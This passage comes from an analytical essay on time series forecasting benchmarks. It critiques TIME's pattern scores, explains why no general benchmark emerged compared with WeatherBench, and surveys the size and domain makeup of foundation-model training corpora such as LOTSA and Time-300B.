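The code is 0011101. In a collection with a median seasonal strength of 0.95, the same series would have the code 0001101.

The linearity feature is negative for falling trends, so a series that falls steeply in a straight line gets the same linearity digit as one with hardly any trend. Qiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between linearity and the other features, and concluded that it measures an independent property. The sign may explain much of the low correlation, because steep rises and steep falls would cancel out.

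Sorting values and cutting them at the median produces two groups with very different averages, even when the values are random. The large differences they report between the high and low groups on every feature are therefore weak justification for the median cuts. They measured these differences with *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and got values between 1.54 and 2.98. Researchers usually call 0.8 large, but random numbers from a bell curve, split the same way, would give a *d* of about 2.65. A more relevant test is whether models behave differently in the two groups.

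Statistical features do show whether a collection of series is general in its seasonality. Qiao and colleagues tested 12 foundation models and divided each model's MASE on each variable by that of the seasonal naive forecast. They combined these ratios with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A score of 0.60 means that the model's error was typically 40% lower than the seasonal naive error.

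| Model | Strongly seasonal series | Weakly seasonal series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 0.565 | 0.654 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | 0.588 | 0.664 |
| TiRex (NXAI) | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| Toto (Datadog) | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| TimesFM 1.0 (Google) | 0.768 | 0.732 |
| Moirai 1.1 (Salesforce) | 0.846 | 0.718 |

Among all 12 models, scores ranged from 0.565 to 0.846 on strongly seasonal series and from 0.654 to 0.732 on weakly seasonal ones. The worst model's error was therefore about 50% larger than the best model's on strongly seasonal series, but only 12% larger on weakly seasonal ones. The choice of baseline does not affect these percentages, because both models' errors are divided by the same seasonal naive error, but it does affect comparisons of one model's scores on the two groups. Moirai 1.1 looks worse on strongly seasonal series partly because the baseline repeats the last cycle, which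 works well there.

The ranking also changed with stationarity. Toto came third on non-stationary series and sixth on stationary ones. TimesFM 2.5 beat Chronos-2 on non-stationary series, but their scores of 0.612 and 0.615 are too close to mean much. Qiao and colleagues also write that most of the models gain more over the seasonal naive forecast on non-stationary series, but in their results only six of the 12 do, and three of those six by 0.004 or less.

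### One source and seven tenths of the variables

The pattern scores also depend on how TIME averages its results. For the main leaderboard, Qiao and colleagues average within each of the 98 tasks, so every task counts equally, but in the pattern scores every variable counts equally. Moirai 2.0, for example, came fifth by task but third on the stationary series, which make up five sixths of the variables. Qiao and colleagues say the right level of averaging is still an open question.

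The list of datasets in TIME helps to explain the difference. Three datasets of processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud contain 4,677 variables, about 71% of the total, but supply only three of the 98 tasks. Azure therefore has about 3% of the weight on the main leaderboard and 71% in the overall average by variable. It also largely determines the medians, so whether a series counts as strongly seasonal in TIME depends mostly on how it compares with the load on a cloud server.

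This limits what we can conclude from the pattern scores about forecasting in general, though they still have some use. Even if every variable from the other datasets fell into the same half, at least two fifths of that half would be Azure data. Capping the number of variables per dataset, as Godahewa and colleagues did when they set up their map, would be a simple improvement.

TIME normally calculates the features from the test period, and uses the whole series only if the test period has fewer than 500 values. Someone using the scores to choose a model can calculate features only from past values, and these may change in the period being forecast. For example, a strongly seasonal series may become less seasonal.

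### What the features leave out

Features calculated from a series alone cannot show what else a forecaster knows. Two shops could have identical sales records, with a sharp jump every few weeks. One shop's jumps might come from promotions planned months ahead, and the other's from unexpected bulk orders. The two series would have the same features and the same code, but a promotions calendar would make only the first shop's jumps easy to forecast.

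A map of the target series would miss the covariates in many realistic tasks. Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues count 30 with covariates whose future values are known, 24 with covariates known only for the past, and 19 with covariates that do not change over time.

Statistical features also don't show what causes a series to change. The height of the tide and a city's electricity demand both have strong, regular cycles, so they may lie close together on a map. But a public holiday changes electricity demand and not the tide, and a new factory can raise demand permanently. A model that did equally well on both series last year might forecast one much better than the other next year.

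Even a collection that fills the whole map may not represent real use, because the map does not show how common each kind of series is. Artificial series that matter to no one could fill it. Nobody has a census of the forecasts that companies, hospitals and governments make, so there is nothing to compare a general benchmark with. The comparison of M5 with two other grocers is more convincing because it has a narrow target. For contests, Makridakis and colleagues suggest getting around the problem with a forecasting "athlon", a set of separate challenges with different characteristics, since a single contest can hardly capture them all.

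Features can therefore give good evidence that a collection is narrow, as M3's crowded map did, but a well-filled map is only weak evidence that a collection is general.

### Finding redundant datasets

If two datasets always rank the models in the same order, a benchmark needs only one of them. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) compares ways of picking a few datasets from a large benchmark and measures how closely the model ranking on the few matches the ranking on all of them. One method, *farthest-first selection*, starts with one dataset and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen, with distances based on descriptions of the datasets.

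In time series classification, this method preserved the ranking better than random choice did when the distances were meaningful. Maps of forecasting data lack this kind of evidence, which connects the distance between datasets to how models behave. The experiments covered classification and language tasks, but not forecasting.

The choice of features may matter less than it seems. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) cites earlier work by the same group showing that six standard feature sets overlap heavily. The paper itself compares feature sets on classification, where a feature is useful if it separates the categories. A useful feature for forecasting would have to separate the series that one model forecasts best from those that another forecasts best.

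Forecasters could run the same experiment on fev-bench, which has a smaller version with 20 of its 100 tasks. Shchur and colleagues chose these to preserve the variety of domains, horizons, covariates and numbers of variables. Forecasters could pick another 20 tasks by statistical features and 20 at random, then check which of the three sets gives a ranking of models closest to that of the full benchmark.

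## Why did no general forecasting benchmark form?

By 2021 forecasters had been running competitions for about forty years and had plenty of public data, but still had no general benchmark. Researchers have blamed the variety of time series, missing context, private ownership of data, the field's habits, and the answers becoming known once the forecast period has passed. Weather forecasters faced some of the same problems and still got a common dataset and common tests, so comparing the two fields helps show which explanations are convincing.

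### Values without fixed limits

Hahn and colleagues thought a benchmark covering every domain would be very hard to build because time series are less constrained than images. A digital picture has a finite number of pixels, each with three colour values in a fixed range, whereas a time series can in principle take any value, and the interval between readings can be anything from nanoseconds to years.

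The lack of a fixed range for time series values has turned out to be a fairly small problem, because developers of foundation models rescale each series before the model processes it. Suppose a shop usually sells 10 items a day and a power grid usually supplies 40,000 megawatts. If we divide each series by its own average, both hover around 1, and a day 20% above normal is 1.2 in both. Amazon's Chronos then assigns each rescaled value to one of a fixed set of levels, typically 4,096, as Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*. It can then predict the next level much as a language model predicts the next word.

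Achour and colleagues tested three foundation models on hourly, daily, weekly and monthly datasets that the models had not trained on. When data were scarce, the models forecast more accurately than traditional methods and gave more reliable ranges for future values.

Rescaling loses some information. If a hospital has 100 beds and 98 are occupied, the number of occupied beds can rise by at most two, but a model that receives only the rescaled series cannot determine that limit.

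Different sampling intervals are harder to deal with. Researchers could resize ImageNet's pictures to a common size because a dog is still recognisable in a smaller picture. But averaging hourly electricity demand into daily values removes the daily cycle, which may be most of what there was to forecast. Developers of foundation models therefore train on many frequencies together, though it is unclear how much this helps. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* criticises earlier tests of this approach for using tiny datasets and poorly tuned statistical models, and for ignoring possible overlap between training and test data.

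Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* that the variety of time series is a deeper problem, because a foundation model forecasts well only on data similar to its training data. They tested three models on artificial combinations of sine waves and on two years of one home's daily electricity use. The models did well on regular waves, worse on irregular ones, and forecast the home's use poorly. The researchers then trained SAMFormer, a network with about 50,000 parameters, on the home's data. Its average error was 4.28, compared with 4.49 for Google's TimesFM, which has over 500 million parameters and which they had also adjusted using the home's data.

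This is weak evidence because it comes from a single home, and without a seasonal naive forecast we can't tell how predictable that home's electricity use was. The same results also include an error of 3.78 for another foundation model, TiReX, which had the same context length and horizon but no training on the home's data. If the test data were the same, TiReX beat both of the models that had trained on that home's data.

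A benchmark can contain very different tasks, as GLUE and M4 did, even if foundation models transfer poorly between domains. The variety of time series makes a general benchmark more work to build, but it doesn't explain why nobody built one.

### Missing context

The past values of a time series may not contain the information needed to predict the next one, whereas a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it. In a 2024 NeurIPS talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, Bergmeir argued that training on more series does not always help, that poor evaluation hides this, and that the solution is to give models other kinds of information, such as text, along with the numbers.

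Identical records can have different futures, as with the two shops whose sales jumped for different reasons, and this can make a score almost meaningless. Suppose two factories both use 100 megawatt-hours of electricity every day. On Monday one closes for maintenance and uses 20, while the other uses 100 as usual. A model given only the records has to make the same forecast for both. If it forecasts 100, its errors are 80 and 0. If it forecasts 60, both errors are 40. Any forecast between 20 and 100 gives an average error of 40, the lowest possible, so the score can't distinguish between models that make quite different forecasts.

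Image recognition also has an obvious goal, 100% accuracy, even if mislabelled and ambiguous pictures keep models slightly below it. Forecasting has no such goal, so *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* tries to estimate the lowest possible error from the data. The team trained five models on each of 940 series to predict 96 steps from the previous 96. They treated the lowest of the five errors as the best current methods can do.

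They then looked for a property of each series that would predict this error. Three standard measures, including the augmented Dickey-Fuller statistic, did not work. The one that did cuts the series into overlapping windows of 192 steps and calculates the strength of the slow and fast waves in each window. It then measures how much these strengths vary from one window to another:

$$\text{Complexity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|A_i-\bar{A}\right\|^2$$

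Here *A*ᵢ is the list of wave strengths in window *i*, *Ā* is the average list, and *N* is the number of windows. A series that repeats the same cycle forever has a complexity near zero. The correlation between complexity and the logarithm of 1 plus the lowest error was 0.78, so complexity accounts for about 60% of the variation in that logarithm.

This is useful for spotting datasets where models have little left to gain, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two factories, because their identical records have the same complexity. The estimate also shows only what these five models could do with past values, and a forecaster with more information might do much better.

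The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has built BISTRO, a foundation model for macroeconomic series, and says that predicting the next value of a series is mathematically identical to predicting the next word in a text. The procedures are similar, but the earlier words of a text are usually much more useful for predicting what comes next than past inflation rates are for predicting future inflation. BISTRO also uses other economic variables as context, and economists can change their assumptions about those variables to see how the forecast changes.

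Missing context is a good reason to distrust some scores, but a benchmark can supply some of it, as M5 and several Kaggle contests did. The practical difficulty is that every dataset needs different context. ImageNet's pictures all had the same basic format, but a retail dataset may include data on promotions and a hospital dataset may include staffing plans, and many models accept neither.

### Private data

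Much of the data that people most want to forecast is private. Companies rarely publish sales or machine readings because competitors could learn from them, and health records raise privacy concerns. In *Synthetic Series-Symbol Data Generation for Time Series Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write that time series collections are smaller than image and text collections partly because of privacy, and that finance and health data are especially scarce in the large collections.

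Their solution is to generate data with a program that builds a random formula from operations such as addition, multiplication and sines, feeds random series into it, and records the result. They made 40 million pairs of series and formulas, with 50 billion values in total, and report that a model trained on them rivals models trained on real data. This may get around the ownership problem for training, but it is much less helpful for testing, because a model that forecasts series from random formulas well may not forecast hospital admissions well.

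Ownership was less of an obstacle for ImageNet because its photographs, though they also belonged to other people, were on the web, unlike a shop's sales records.

Private ownership of data can't be the main reason no general benchmark formed. Governments, grid operators and weather services publish large amounts of data, and Hahn and colleagues found 53 public datasets. Companies also released sales data for Kaggle contests. Forecasters could have built a benchmark that covered many domains, although it would have had too little data from factories and hospitals.

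### Too many measures and no permanent organiser

Forecasting research is spread over many fields. Around two thirds of the papers that Hahn and colleagues found through Web of Science came from the five largest domains, and 35% covered weather, wind, air quality and other environmental topics. Someone who wants to show that a neural network can predict air pollution will compare it with other pollution forecasts, and gains little from testing it on supermarket sales. Hahn and colleagues add that publishing the data is not such an author's first concern. This explains many of the missing formats and broken links they found.

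These researchers also use different error measures. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 40, with no dominant one. Different measures reward different forecasts. Suppose a product sells nothing on six days out of ten and 10 units on each of the other four. If a model always forecasts 0, its mean absolute error is 4 and its mean squared error is 40. If it always forecasts 4, the average daily sales, the errors are 4.8 and 24. Absolute error therefore favours forecasting no sales, while squared error favours the forecast that gets the total right. A shop ordering stock would probably prefer the forecast of 4.

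Someone with authority can still choose a measure, as the organisers of GLUE and M4 did. Forecasting may lack a standard measure more because it has no central organiser than the other way round.

Without an organiser who scores everyone's forecasts, even scores for the same model on the same data don't agree. Saqur and colleagues collected results for DLinear, the simple linear model, on ETTh2 at a horizon of 720 steps:

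| Who ran the model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| DLinear's developers | 0.605 |
| Another team | 0.839 |
| Saqur and colleagues | 0.743 |

Different look-back windows may explain some of the gap. In the same comparison, an autoregression, a classical method that predicts each value from a weighted sum of earlier ones, had an error of 0.394. A paper whose new model had an error of 0.6 could have presented it as a clear improvement by copying the second DLinear figure and leaving out the autoregression.

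ImageNet's organisers prevented such disagreements by scoring every entry themselves each year. Forecasting never had a yearly general contest. A lack of money doesn't fully explain this, since Kaggle's sponsors and M6 offered prizes. Each Kaggle sponsor paid for a solution to its own problem, and the M competitions changed their data and aims each time.

Proposals for a general benchmark also tended to reuse familiar data. In *Building a Multivariate Time Series Benchmarking Datasets Inspired by Natural Language Processing*, Mustafa and Heinrich (2024) wanted to follow the example of GLUE, but chose M4 and the widely used electricity data as their two forecasting datasets.

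### Answers that everyone knows

Benchmark organisers can hide the later values of a private time series, as ImageNet's organisers hid their test labels, but they cannot hide the later values of a public series such as national electricity demand. Once the values are public, researchers can tune their methods to them, as some did with M3, and the values can also leak into a model's training data.

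A forecasting benchmark is hard to maintain because somebody has to replace the test data regularly. New data appear every day, so people can still build one, but they need an institution that keeps collecting the data and publishing them in the same form.

### What weather had

Weather forecasters have such an institution in ECMWF, the European weather centre. It produces *ERA5*, an hourly record of the world's atmosphere from 1940 to the present that anyone can download. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, meaning it combines measurements with a weather model. For each 12-hour period, ECMWF starts with a forecast from the previous period and corrects it with observations made during the current one. This gives a best estimate of temperature, wind, humidity and other variables on a grid with points about 30 km apart, including places where nobody took a measurement.

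Before 2020, researchers who trained neural networks to forecast the global weather, like other forecasters, had no common dataset. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) reviewed four existing studies. One used part of the ERA5 reanalysis, two treated the output of climate models as real weather, and the fourth used a different reanalysis and only the northern hemisphere, so nobody could compare their results. Rasp and colleagues cited ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as examples of what a common dataset could do, and set out to provide one for weather.

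They took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018 and reduced them to coarser grids, because a single level of the atmosphere at full detail took up almost 700 GB. They reserved 2017 and 2018 for testing. The main task was to predict two variables three and five days ahead, air pressure patterns at a height of about 5.5 km and temperature at about 1.5 km. The score was the root mean squared error, with each grid point weighted by the area it represents. They also published scores for several baselines, so that newcomers would know what they had to beat. These are the errors for temperature, in degrees Celsius:

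| Forecast | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (no change) | 4.23 | 4.56 |
| Past average for the calendar week | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Linear regression | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| Simple neural network | 2.87 | 3.37 |
| ECMWF's physical model on a coarse grid | 1.85 | 2.52 |
| ECMWF's operational forecast | 1.36 | 2.03 |

At five days, the neural network was barely better than forecasting the average for the time of year, and its error was about two thirds higher than that of ECMWF's operational forecast. This table shows readers how good a new model is. The long-horizon results tables rarely made this clear, since many of them omitted even persistence.

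Three years later, *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reported that Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast had lower errors than ECMWF's main operational forecast on many measures. WeatherBench probably deserves only part of the credit. Studies that used the first version worked on coarse grids and did not come close to the accuracy of the physical models. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast trained on about 40 years of ERA5 at its full horizontal resolution, so the public record was probably more important than the ranking.

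WeatherBench 2 tests models on forecasts that start at midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020. Rasp and colleagues chose that year partly so that other teams could use more recent years for independent tests, and they can move to a later year when they update the benchmark. This is a simple way to handle test data whose outcomes are already known, but it relies on developers not training on the test year.

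Even WeatherBench 2 is not quite a GLUE for weather, because it has separate headline scores for eight variables. Its organisers say people should not treat it as a challenge with a single leaderboard, since users need different things from a forecast. ERA5 is also a flawed standard of truth. Its rainfall figures sometimes differ greatly from rain gauge measurements. Its estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, while an operational forecast can use only those from up to three hours later. Forecasts that start from ERA5 therefore have an advantage they would not have in real time. For GraphCast, the difference in error was up to 5%.

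Weather had several advantages that other domains mostly lack. Public institutions were already paying to collect the data. The World Meteorological Organization and ECMWF had established how to score forecasts long before neural networks became competitive, so WeatherBench 2 could adopt their rules. ECMWF's own forecast was a strong, trusted baseline. Researchers also had an idea of how much improvement was possible. As of 2023, they estimated that weather outside the tropics is predictable up to about 15 days ahead in principle and about 10 in practice.

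ERA5 is also unusually complete. The present state of the atmosphere largely determines the weather for the next few days, and ERA5 describes that state everywhere on Earth. The "weather" dataset in the long-horizon collection contains only measurements from Germany, so it omits storms over the Atlantic that will arrive within days. A shop's sales record omits even more of what determines next week's sales.

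Electricity demand forecasting probably comes closest to having the advantages of weather forecasting, because grid operators publish data continuously. But every grid has its own customers, holidays and power stations, whereas all weather forecasters predict the same atmosphere.

Weather also shows that the variety of values was not a serious obstacle, since pressure, wind and rainfall have different units and behave very differently. The most convincing explanations for the absence of a general benchmark are therefore missing context and the lack of an institution to maintain one.

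### Should each domain have its own benchmark?

Some researchers doubt that forecasters should want a general benchmark. Saqur and colleagues argue for separate evaluations for different kinds of task. To show how averages can mislead, they describe a joke competition for the world's best athlete, in which one of them competes with eight stars, including the sprinter Usain Bolt and the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at running, cricket, football and chess. The researcher is worse than the specialists at their own sports but fairly good at everything, and wins with an average score of 0.98, against 0.96 for Carlsen and 0.93 for Bolt. They made up the scoring to produce this result, and asked chatbots to estimate how the stars would do outside their own sports.

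They connect this to *Stein's paradox*, a result in statistics. If you estimate three or more unrelated quantities from noisy data, you can reduce the total squared error you should expect by pulling all the estimates towards a common value. Suppose we estimate the average daily sales of four shops from one noisy reading each, and then move every estimate halfway to the average of the four readings, 11.5. The real method calculates how far to move them, but this simple version shows the effect:

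| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C | Shop D | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 9 | 10 | 11 | 20 | |
| Reading | 5 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 48 |
| Moved halfway to 11.5 | 8.25 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 15.75 | 29.25 |

The total error falls by more than a third, but the estimate for shop D, which is unlike the others, gets much worse. Saqur and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many series may similarly have good average scores but forecast unusual series poorly. This is an analogy that they did not test with an experiment. The average is the right measure for some users. A retailer with 30,000 products may accept worse forecasts for a few of them in return for a lower total error.

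Saqur and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise claims about particular domains. Forecasting papers report good results on the long-horizon weather dataset without comparing their models with GraphCast or testing them on WeatherBench. They also object that some of these papers claim to forecast 30 days or more ahead, when good weather models are reliable for 10 to 12 days at most. That objection seems mistaken for the usual version of the test, whose longest horizon is five days. But their main point is still right, because a meteorologist can learn very little from a model's high rank among general forecasting models.

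Rob Hyndman, who helped build the Monash archive, has similar worries about companies that choose a model from a public ranking. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), he recommends that they test models on their own data with rolling windows, because an average over many domains can hide large differences in how well a model forecasts the kind of series a company has. Benchmarks also rarely report what a model costs to run or how well it performs after a sudden change. He considers Bergmeir's article *LLMs and Foundational Models* (2024) the strongest independent criticism of foundation models, and says Bergmeir's main complaint is that papers compare these models with badly tuned statistical methods.

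There is also a theoretical argument against general models, and so against ranking them. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no method is better than the others on average across all conceivable problems. Ross, in *On foundation models for time series*, cites an earlier reply, made about language models, that a foundation model may not be meant to do well at every conceivable task. Most conceivable series are pure noise, which nobody wants to forecast. A general benchmark, too, needs to cover only the kinds of series that people forecast.

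The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Saqur and colleagues cite GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark, as a good example of fixed data splits, open code and a public ranking. A general benchmark can also include a separate score for each domain, as GLUE did for each task. Domain benchmarks would still need much of what weather forecasting had. In retail, for example, several competing companies would have to publish their sales, agree on how to score forecasts, and keep supplying new data. The closest example so far is M5, which covered only one company and ran once.

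## How much training data have foundation models brought?

ImageNet gave computer vision both a common test and a large body of training data. Forecasters still lacked a common test when the developers of time series foundation models began to supply the training data. Before then, the Monash archive and the datasets in Amazon's GluonTS software together held about a billion values. By 2026, Google was training on more than a trillion. These totals are hard to interpret because they consist mostly of weather records, Wikipedia page views and computer-generated series.

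### How a foundation model learns to forecast

Global models, such as those that won M5, forecast the same series they trained on. A foundation model has to forecast series that were not in its training data, without further training. Developers call this *zero-shot forecasting*.

In training, a program picks a random stretch of a random series, rescales it and gives the model only the beginning. The model forecasts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. This repeats many thousands of times. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's TimesFM gets several training examples from each stretch. The model reads values in blocks of 32, called *patches*, and forecasts 128 values at a time. It forecasts values 33 to 160 from the first 32, values 65 to 192 from the first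 64, and so on, so a history of 512 values gives 16 examples. The program hides up to 31 values at the start, so that the model also trains on histories whose length isn't a multiple of 32.

A foundation model can learn only patterns that occur in its training data. A model trained only on hourly road traffic would learn that patterns repeat every 24 steps, which doesn't help it forecast monthly sales, where they repeat every 12. Developers therefore need data from many domains and frequencies, but the existing archives were small. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) warned in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* that training a large model on these archives might lead to misleading conclusions about what such models can do.

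### The main collections

*Lag-Llama* (Rasul, Ashok and colleagues, 2023) used one of the earliest collections, which was small. It combined 27 public datasets from six domains, including energy, transport and cloud computing, and kept 7,965 series for training after setting some aside for testing.

Das and colleagues at Google had far more data to draw on. They used the hourly views of all Wikimedia pages from 2012 to November 2023, and Google Trends figures on how often people searched for about 22,000 popular terms. They left out less popular terms because those series were more than half empty. They added M4, Favorita's grocery sales, and the electricity, traffic and weather data from the long-horizon collection.

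For Amazon's *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) assembled 55 public datasets from the Monash archive, the M competitions, Kaggle and elsewhere, and trained on 28 of them. Salesforce built LOTSA, the Large-scale Open Time Series Archive, to train its Moirai models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Time-MoE*, then introduced Time-300B, which combines public datasets with some synthetic series. They also wrote a program to clean it, because missing and invalid values can make training unstable.

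| Collection | First used for | Datasets or series | Values (billions) | Public download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-Llama's corpus | Lag-Llama, 2023 | 7,965 series | About 0.35 | Yes, from the original sources |
| TimesFM's corpus | TimesFM, 2023 | 207 million series | 381 | Not as a collection |
| Chronos corpus | Chronos, 2024 | 28 datasets, 890,000 series | 84 | Yes |
| LOTSA | Moirai, 2024 | 105 datasets | 27.6 | Yes |
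| Time-300B | Time-MoE, 2024 | 48 million sequences | 309 | Yes |
| GIFT-Eval pretraining set | GIFT-Eval, 2024 | 88 datasets | About 230 | Yes |

The Time Series Pile, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built for a model called MOMENT, is much smaller, at 1.13 billion values by Shi and colleagues' count. It includes data for classification and anomaly detection as well as forecasting.

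Some of the data belongs to companies that keep it private. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, trained its Toto model partly on measurements from its own service. Nixtla has never published the roughly 100 billion values it used to train TimeGPT. Other researchers can test these models, but they can't inspect the private data or train their own models on it.

The newest collections mostly reuse older ones. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which tests Google's TimesFM-3 against classical methods, reports that the model's training data contain over a trillion values. These values come from the GIFT-Eval pretraining set, Wikipedia views up to November 2023, Google Trends figures up to the end of 2022, and synthetic and altered series. The Wikipedia data end in the same month as those used for the first TimesFM.

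### What a billion values amount to

Ten years of an hourly series contain 87,600 values, and ten years of a monthly series contain 120. This 730-fold difference overstates how much more a model can learn from the hourly series. The hourly series contains thousands of days from which to learn daily cycles, but both series cover ten Christmases and perhaps one recession, so a model can learn equally little from either about how a recession affects sales.

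TimesFM's Wikipedia data show the effect clearly, because Das and colleagues added up the same page views by hour, day, week and month.

| Frequency | Series (millions) | Values (billions) | Average series length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 5.6 | 239.1 | 42,632 values (4.9 years) |
| Daily | 68.4 | 115.1 | 1,682 values (4.6 years) |
| Weekly | 66.6 | 16.4 | 247 values (4.7 years) |
| Monthly | 63.2 | 3.8 | 60 values (5.0 years) |

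The average series covers about five years at every frequency, so although there are 11 times as many monthly series as hourly ones, the monthly series hold one sixty-third as many values. Many page views also count towards the total several times, once at each frequency. The weekly and monthly versions are still useful because the model has to train on slower data, but they contain no events that the faster versions lack.

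The number of series can mislead too. The Chronos corpus includes *WeatherBench*, a weather dataset based on the ERA5 record. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists the hourly version at 225,280 series averaging 350,639 values, or 40 years, each. That makes 79 billion values, about 94% of the corpus. But these series measure the same atmosphere at points on a grid, and neighboring points usually have similar weather.

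Woo and colleagues put the size of LOTSA at 27.6 billion values, while Aksu and colleagues, five of whom had also worked on LOTSA, put it at 231 billion. Climate data probably explain the gap. LOTSA's table lists 4.2 billion climate values. *FlowState* (2025), which describes another foundation model, lists 4.1 billion for two climate collections, ERA5 and CMIP6. *FlowState*'s ERA5 figure works out at 8,736 hourly values per series, which is exactly 52 weeks. The smaller total therefore seems to include only one year of the climate data, and the larger total all the years.

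In *t0*, a report on a new foundation model, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) left three sources out of the GIFT-Eval pretraining set: the climate collections ERA5 and CMIP6, which were so large and uniform, and one cryptocurrency series, which was so volatile. About 25 billion values to forecast remained, or roughly 30 billion with covariates, so nearly nine tenths of the set was climate data.

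Much of the remaining data in these collections is energy data, and most of that comes from Buildings-900K, a dataset of hourly electricity use. The FlowState list has 15.7 billion values for Buildings-900K, compared with 16.4 billion for all the energy data in LOTSA. Buildings-900K comes from computer simulations of American buildings rather than meter readings, and CMIP6 is the output of climate models, so a large part of what these collections count as real data is simulated.

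### Which domains are missing

Wang and colleagues, who generated training series from random formulas, also compared the domains in four large collections. UTSD is the training data for the Timer model, and the last row covers the data from a study of how accuracy grows with scale.

| Collection | Weather, climate and nature | Energy | Transport | Sales | Health | Finance and economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
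| LOTSA | 15.2% | 59.2% | 17.7% | 0.72% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| UTSD | 89% | 7.5% | 2.2% | 0.09% | 0.10% | Under 0.001% |
| Time-300B | 90.5% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.01% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| Scaling study | 32.7% | 16.2% | 33.3% | 0.96% | 1.6% | None listed |

LOTSA and UTSD each have about 16 to 17 billion energy values and 4.9 billion transport values. They otherwise look very different, probably because UTSD has 201 billion nature values and LOTSA's table doesn't count every year of climate data.

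Time-300B has 471,040 healthcare values, fewer than a heart-rate monitor that records once a minute produces in a year (525,600). It has even fewer finance values, 413,696.

Part of this imbalance comes from counting values rather than datasets. LOTSA has 23 datasets for economics and finance, as many as for transport, so economics would be one of its best-covered domains by number of datasets. But economic statistics usually come out monthly or quarterly, and LOTSA's monthly, quarterly and yearly data together make up only about 0.05% of its values. More than 97% of its values are hourly or more frequent.

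Developers also don't have to train on the data in these proportions. Rasul and colleagues sampled datasets according to how many series they had, regardless of length. Das and colleagues gave equal weight to four groups of real data: hourly or faster, daily, weekly and monthly. This gives monthly series far more weight in training than their share of the values.

But changing the proportions can't add information. Time-MoE trained for 100,000 rounds on about 4.2 million values each, or 419 billion in total. If the team had divided these equally among the nine categories in Time-300B, the model would have seen each finance value more than 100,000 times on average. It would probably have memorised those few series instead of learning how financial data behave in general.

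Wang and colleagues expect this imbalance to make models much less accurate in the neglected domains. That is plausible, but they base it on general scaling laws, not on an experiment that changes the mix of domains.

### Compared with images and text

When Woo and colleagues built LOTSA, they compared the roughly one billion values in existing archives with the trillions of *tokens*, words or pieces of words, in language models' training data. TimesFM-3's trillion values close much of that gap if each value counts as a token, but models differ in how many values they put in a token. TimesFM-3 turns each patch of 32 values into one token, so its trillion values make about 31 billion tokens. Time-MoE treats every value as a token, so the same data would give it a trillion.

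*TsLLM* (Parker, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the size of a dataset depends on the unit used to count it. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 channels and 100 readings a second covers about ten heartbeats and has 12,000 values. The same recording takes 84,000 tokens when written out as text for a language model, but about 375 when split into patches of 32 values.

Time-300B has 48 million sequences, while the ImageNet challenge had about 1.3 million training images, but these counts are also hard to compare. Nearly two thirds of the sequences are in the nature category, where one sequence can closely resemble another from a nearby place or the following month, whereas ImageNet's photographs showed separate scenes in 1,000 categories.

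Some values in a time series are also more useful for training than others. In an hourly temperature series, each value is usually close to the one before, so a model learns little from most of them. Text has predictable words too, but a page also contains facts and arguments that a model could not have predicted from the previous page.

Data from other fields don't seem to make up for the shortage of time series data. Ansari and colleagues initialized some versions of Chronos with the parameters of language models trained on text. These versions ended up with higher training errors than versions initialized randomly, and their forecasts were no better. Parker and colleagues found little good time series data in the text collections used to train language models.

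### Series made by computer

Developers can also write programs that generate unlimited series, with frequencies and patterns that real data lack. To train TimesFM, Das and colleagues made 3 million series of 2,048 values each by adding together random waves, trends, sudden steps and *ARMA* processes, in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier random shocks. These series made up only 1.6% of the values in the training data but supplied 20% of the training examples.

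Chronos uses a more flexible method called KernelSynth, which draws random curves from *Gaussian processes*. In a Gaussian process, a formula called a *kernel* sets how closely the values at any two times are related. One kernel produces a daily cycle by making values a day apart nearly equal, another produces a straight trend, and a third produces slow, smooth changes by making neighbouring values similar. KernelSynth picks several kernels at random and adds or multiplies them. Adding the cycle and trend kernels gives a cycle on top of a steady rise or fall, while multiplying them gives a cycle whose swings grow over time.

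Ansari and colleagues also mix real series together, a method they call TSMixup. It rescales up to three series from the training data and takes a weighted average. In this invented example, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, rescaled | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Series B, rescaled | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mixture | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

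The mixture has A's up-and-down pattern and a weaker version of B's rise. Chronos was trained on 10 million series from this procedure and a million from KernelSynth. About a third of the 10 million were unmixed originals.

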